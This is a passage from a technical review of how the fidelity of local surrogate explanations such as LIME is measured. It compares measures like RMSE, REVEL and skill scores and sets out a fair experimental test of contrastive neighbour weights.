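The two surrogates from the eight-neighbour example also show how much the comparison depends on the choice of measure. In all but the last two rows, each surrogate is evaluated only on the neighbours it was fitted to.

| Measure | Near neighbours | Far neighbours | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.063 | 0.002 | Far |
| REVEL's local fidelity | 0.94 | 0.998 | Far |
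| Weighted R² | 0.97 | 0.90 | Near |
| F1 on predicted classes | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| AUC on predicted classes | 1 | Undefined | None |
| Error at the instance | 0 | 0.45 | Near |
| RMSE on the near neighbours | 0.063 | 0.567 | Near |

Weighted R² gets this case right because it measures error relative to how much the outputs vary, and they barely vary in the flat region. But it can still be high when the surrogate is wrong. In the earlier example with two groups, a surrogate with the wrong sign reached an R² of 0.9 because the black box's outputs were close to a straight line over the wrong neighbours.

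F1 and AUC, which Raza and colleagues used for ITL-LIME, use only the black box's predicted classes. Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, object to F1 for two reasons. Most neighbours of an instance share its class, so the classes are unbalanced. If 95 of 100 neighbours are positive, a surrogate that always predicts "positive" has an F1 of 0.97. F1 also counts outputs as close as 0.49 from the surrogate and 0.51 from the black box as a full error. AUC needs no cut-off for the surrogate, but it is undefined when the black box gives every neighbour the same class.

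REVEL replaces F1 with the average of

1 − |f(z) − g(z)| / C

over the neighbourhood, where f(z) and g(z) are lists of class probabilities and C is the largest possible distance between two such lists. The score runs from 0 to 1 and needs no cut-off. However, it has no correction for flat regions, which is why the bad encoder gets 0.998 in the table. Sevillano-García and colleagues ran into a related problem when they cut images into more patches. LIME's score rose, and they acknowledged that their choice of neighbourhood had biased the result, since finer patches kept the altered images closer to the original.

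**A fixed, dense test sample** is better because every surrogate has to predict the same points. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* uses 50,000 points per instance, so chance in the test sample hardly matters. But it draws them from the same distribution that LEMON and the paper's own method, HF-LIME, use for fitting, while LIME samples more widely and relies on weights. On average, HF-LIME's error was 65% lower than LIME's, and LEMON's was 47% lower. LEMON's surrogate is linear like LIME's, so much of the improvement must come from the sampling.

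Even with a fixed sample, a poor fit near the instance can go unnoticed. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a neural network on two interlocking crescents of points and explained it at 50 places along its decision boundary. Each explanation used 3,000 neighbours for fitting and another 4,500 for testing, all generated with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1.

| Distance from the instance | Share of test points | Mean squared error |
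|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 |

The overall figure is half the error close to the instance, because so few test points are there. Burger therefore recommends reporting the error by region, along with a skill score:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's error) / (error of a constant)

Skill compares a surrogate's error with the error from predicting a constant, the black box's average output over the fitting neighbours. In a flat region the constant does well, so a surrogate can have a small error and still have low skill. Average skill was 0.26 close to the instance and 0.74 overall. Comparing with a constant is also a quick way to detect failure. LIME's RMSE for a neural network in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* reached 0.985, while always predicting a probability of 0.5 would give an RMSE of at most 0.5.

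Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, define neighbourhood fidelity as the average squared error over a stated distribution around the instance. Point fidelity is the error at the instance alone, so it doesn't measure whether the slopes are right. They tested LIME and MAPLE with the same distribution, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every standardized column, even though the two methods fit to different neighbourhoods. This is fairer than using a different test for each method, but the test is less local in tables with more columns. A typical test point is 0.26 from the instance in their smallest table, which has 7 columns, and 1.0 in their largest, which has 102.

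The names of fidelity measures vary between papers. *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses "fidelity" for the error at the instance and "instability" for the average error on the instance's nearest real records.

### No neutral test

Fixing the test distribution stops the weights from changing the test, but someone must still choose that distribution, and the choice can determine which explanation scores best. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that no explanation is accurate on every neighbourhood unless a permitted surrogate can match the black box everywhere. Let d be the lowest worst-case error that any permitted surrogate can achieve over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is on one neighbourhood, its worst error on some other neighbourhood is at least d. If the black box is far from linear, d is large.

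They also showed the effect on 100 predictions from a neural network that estimates life expectancy. They altered the features that each method had ranked as least important and measured how much the output changed, which should be very little if the ranking is right. LIME, KernelSHAP and three similar methods did best when altering a feature meant setting it to zero, and two gradient methods did best when it meant adding Gaussian noise. Each group did best on the kind of change it is built on, since LIME and KernelSHAP estimate the effect of removing features and a gradient describes the effect of small changes.

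The same pattern appears in the 2026 benchmark *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, which covers 32 tables. One of its metrics alters features and measures whether the output changes in line with the explanation, on a scale from −1 to 1. Feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records the change in output, averaged between 0.79 and 0.99, depending on how accurate the black box was and whether its prediction was right. Kernel SHAP averaged between 0.21 and 0.57, and LIME between −0.10 and 0.50. The paper attributes feature ablation's near-perfect scores to the similarity between its procedure and the metric's. On another metric, which removes features in order of importance, the three methods' averages never differed by more than 0.05.

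The benchmark's results for LIME also depend on the settings used. The benchmark ran LIME with a kernel width of 0.1 and 200 neighbours per instance, even on a table with 1,776 features. A low score under these settings is weak evidence against LIME in general.

Human judgement isn't a neutral test either. When Mihaila and colleagues compared explanations with words that people had marked, the ranking of methods depended on the score they used. On film reviews, LIME-LLM scored higher on ROC-AUC (0.681 to 0.665) but lower on PR-AUC (0.425 to 0.483) than integrated gradients, a method that uses the network's internals. PR-AUC is more sensitive to unmarked words ranked near the top.

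### Testing the coefficients

All the fidelity scores based on outputs have another limit, because surrogates with different coefficients can predict equally well. Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest trained on census records and tested every surrogate on the 50 nearest held-out records. Shuffling each column of the neighbours separately, which breaks the correlations between columns, changed the top-ranked feature in 20% of explanations. Redrawing the neighbours changed it in 8%. The mean squared error was 0.0064 with both the original and the redrawn neighbours, and 0.0066 with the shuffled ones.

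Researchers need a black box whose local effects they know to tell which coefficients are right. A linear black box is useful for finding bugs, but it can't separate good weights from bad ones, since almost any weights recover its coefficients. Researchers also have to compare quantities on the same scale. When Han and colleagues explained a linear model, the gradient methods recovered its coefficients, while LIME recovered each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. For a coefficient of 2 and a feature value of 3, LIME should therefore return 6.

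The right answer must also come from the black box's formula rather than from the process that generated the data, which can be misleading. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example with two measurements, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is noise. The best model computes x₁ − x₂ to remove the noise, so x₂ has a coefficient of −1 even though it contains no information about s on its own. Gjølbye and colleagues want explanations to give such features no importance, and they test for this on synthetic images with known signal pixels. That aim is reasonable for studying the data, but as a test of fidelity it would penalize LIME for correctly reporting what the model does.

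### A fair test of contrastive weights

A fair test would change the distance and keep everything else the same:

1. For each instance, draw one set of neighbours and query the black box once for each of them.
2. Choose a separate test sample before computing any weights.
3. Compute the distances with the contrastive encoder and with each rival.
4. Adjust each kernel width until all the weightings have the same effective sample size, and repeat this at several sizes, such as 50, 200 and 1,000.
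5. Fit the same kind of surrogate each time, without a penalty.
6. Compare the scores instance by instance.

If the methods being compared use the same neighbours, better sampling cannot explain a gain in fidelity. Raza and colleagues' ablation of ITL-LIME kept the same records and changed their weights, but it is unclear whether the LIME-LLM comparison also kept the neighbours the same.

The test sample should match the explanation's purpose. A sample of the records nearest to the instance favours weights based on whichever distance selected it, raw or embedding. Laugel and colleagues' small ball around the instance is defined by raw distance, so it favours raw weights. For a refused loan, a better sample might contain the changes in income and debt that the applicant could realistically make. If no purpose is obvious, researchers can report results on several samples. A ranking that reverses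 between the raw and embedding samples shows only that each method does better on the sample selected with its own distance.

The test points should also be records that could exist. When Burger added Gaussian noise to five columns of census records, 73% of the results broke a physical constraint, mostly because capital gains or losses became negative. If both values start at zero, independent noise makes at least one of them negative three times out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations did no better. Real records avoid this problem, but they should be ones that neither the black box nor the encoder trained on.

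Matching the effective sample size prevents one weighting from scoring higher just because it is more concentrated, and it keeps overfitting comparable. With ten features and 30 equally weighted neighbours, a linear surrogate fitted to pure noise has an average R² of 10/29, or 0.34, on those neighbours. With 300 neighbours the figure is 0.03. Han and colleagues point out that LIME implementations don't normally hold out neighbours to detect such overfitting. Dropping the penalty keeps small weights from shrinking the coefficients, but the smallest effective sample size then has to be well above the number of features.

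The meaning of a better result for the contrastive encoder depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Each row below gives the conclusion if an alternative does as well as the contrastive encoder.

| Rival distance | Conclusion from a tie |
|---|---|
| Raw distance with a tuned width | A better kernel width is enough |
| Encoder with random, untrained weights | The training adds nothing |
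| Autoencoder trained on the same records | The contrastive objective adds nothing |
| The black box's last hidden layer | Access to the black box's internals adds nothing |

The kernel width should be tuned for both the raw distance and the contrastive encoder, on instances not used in the comparison, because LIME's default width may make the raw distance a weak baseline. If distances in the black box's last hidden layer give clearly higher fidelity than those from the contrastive encoder, the encoder is probably missing something that the black box uses.

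Comparing the weightings on the same instances removes much of the noise, because some instances are hard to explain under any weighting. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.08 across instances, and the scores from two weightings have a correlation of 0.8. With 40 instances, the standard error of the average difference is 0.008, compared with 0.018 if the researcher ignores the pairing. Detecting a true difference of 0.01 with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 200 instances.

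Explaining more instances doesn't make up for testing a single black box or a single trained encoder. Burger spread the 250 explanations over ten random splits of the data, training a new forest on each, and warned that the splits are not independent because they share records. Contrastive training is random too, so the encoder needs several training runs, and the results should include the variation between them.

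The final part of the test would use black boxes with known effects. Suppose the output follows one linear rule when a switch column is negative and another when it is positive, as in the artificial data of Yoon and colleagues. In the first version, the switch is independent of every other column, as in their data, so contrastive weights should recover the coefficients no better than raw distance does. In the second, several columns change with the switch, so the records form two groups that an encoder could learn to separate. If contrastive weights outperform the tuned raw distance only in the second version, their advantage comes from the structure of the data. If they outperform it equally in both, a flaw in the experiment is the more likely cause.
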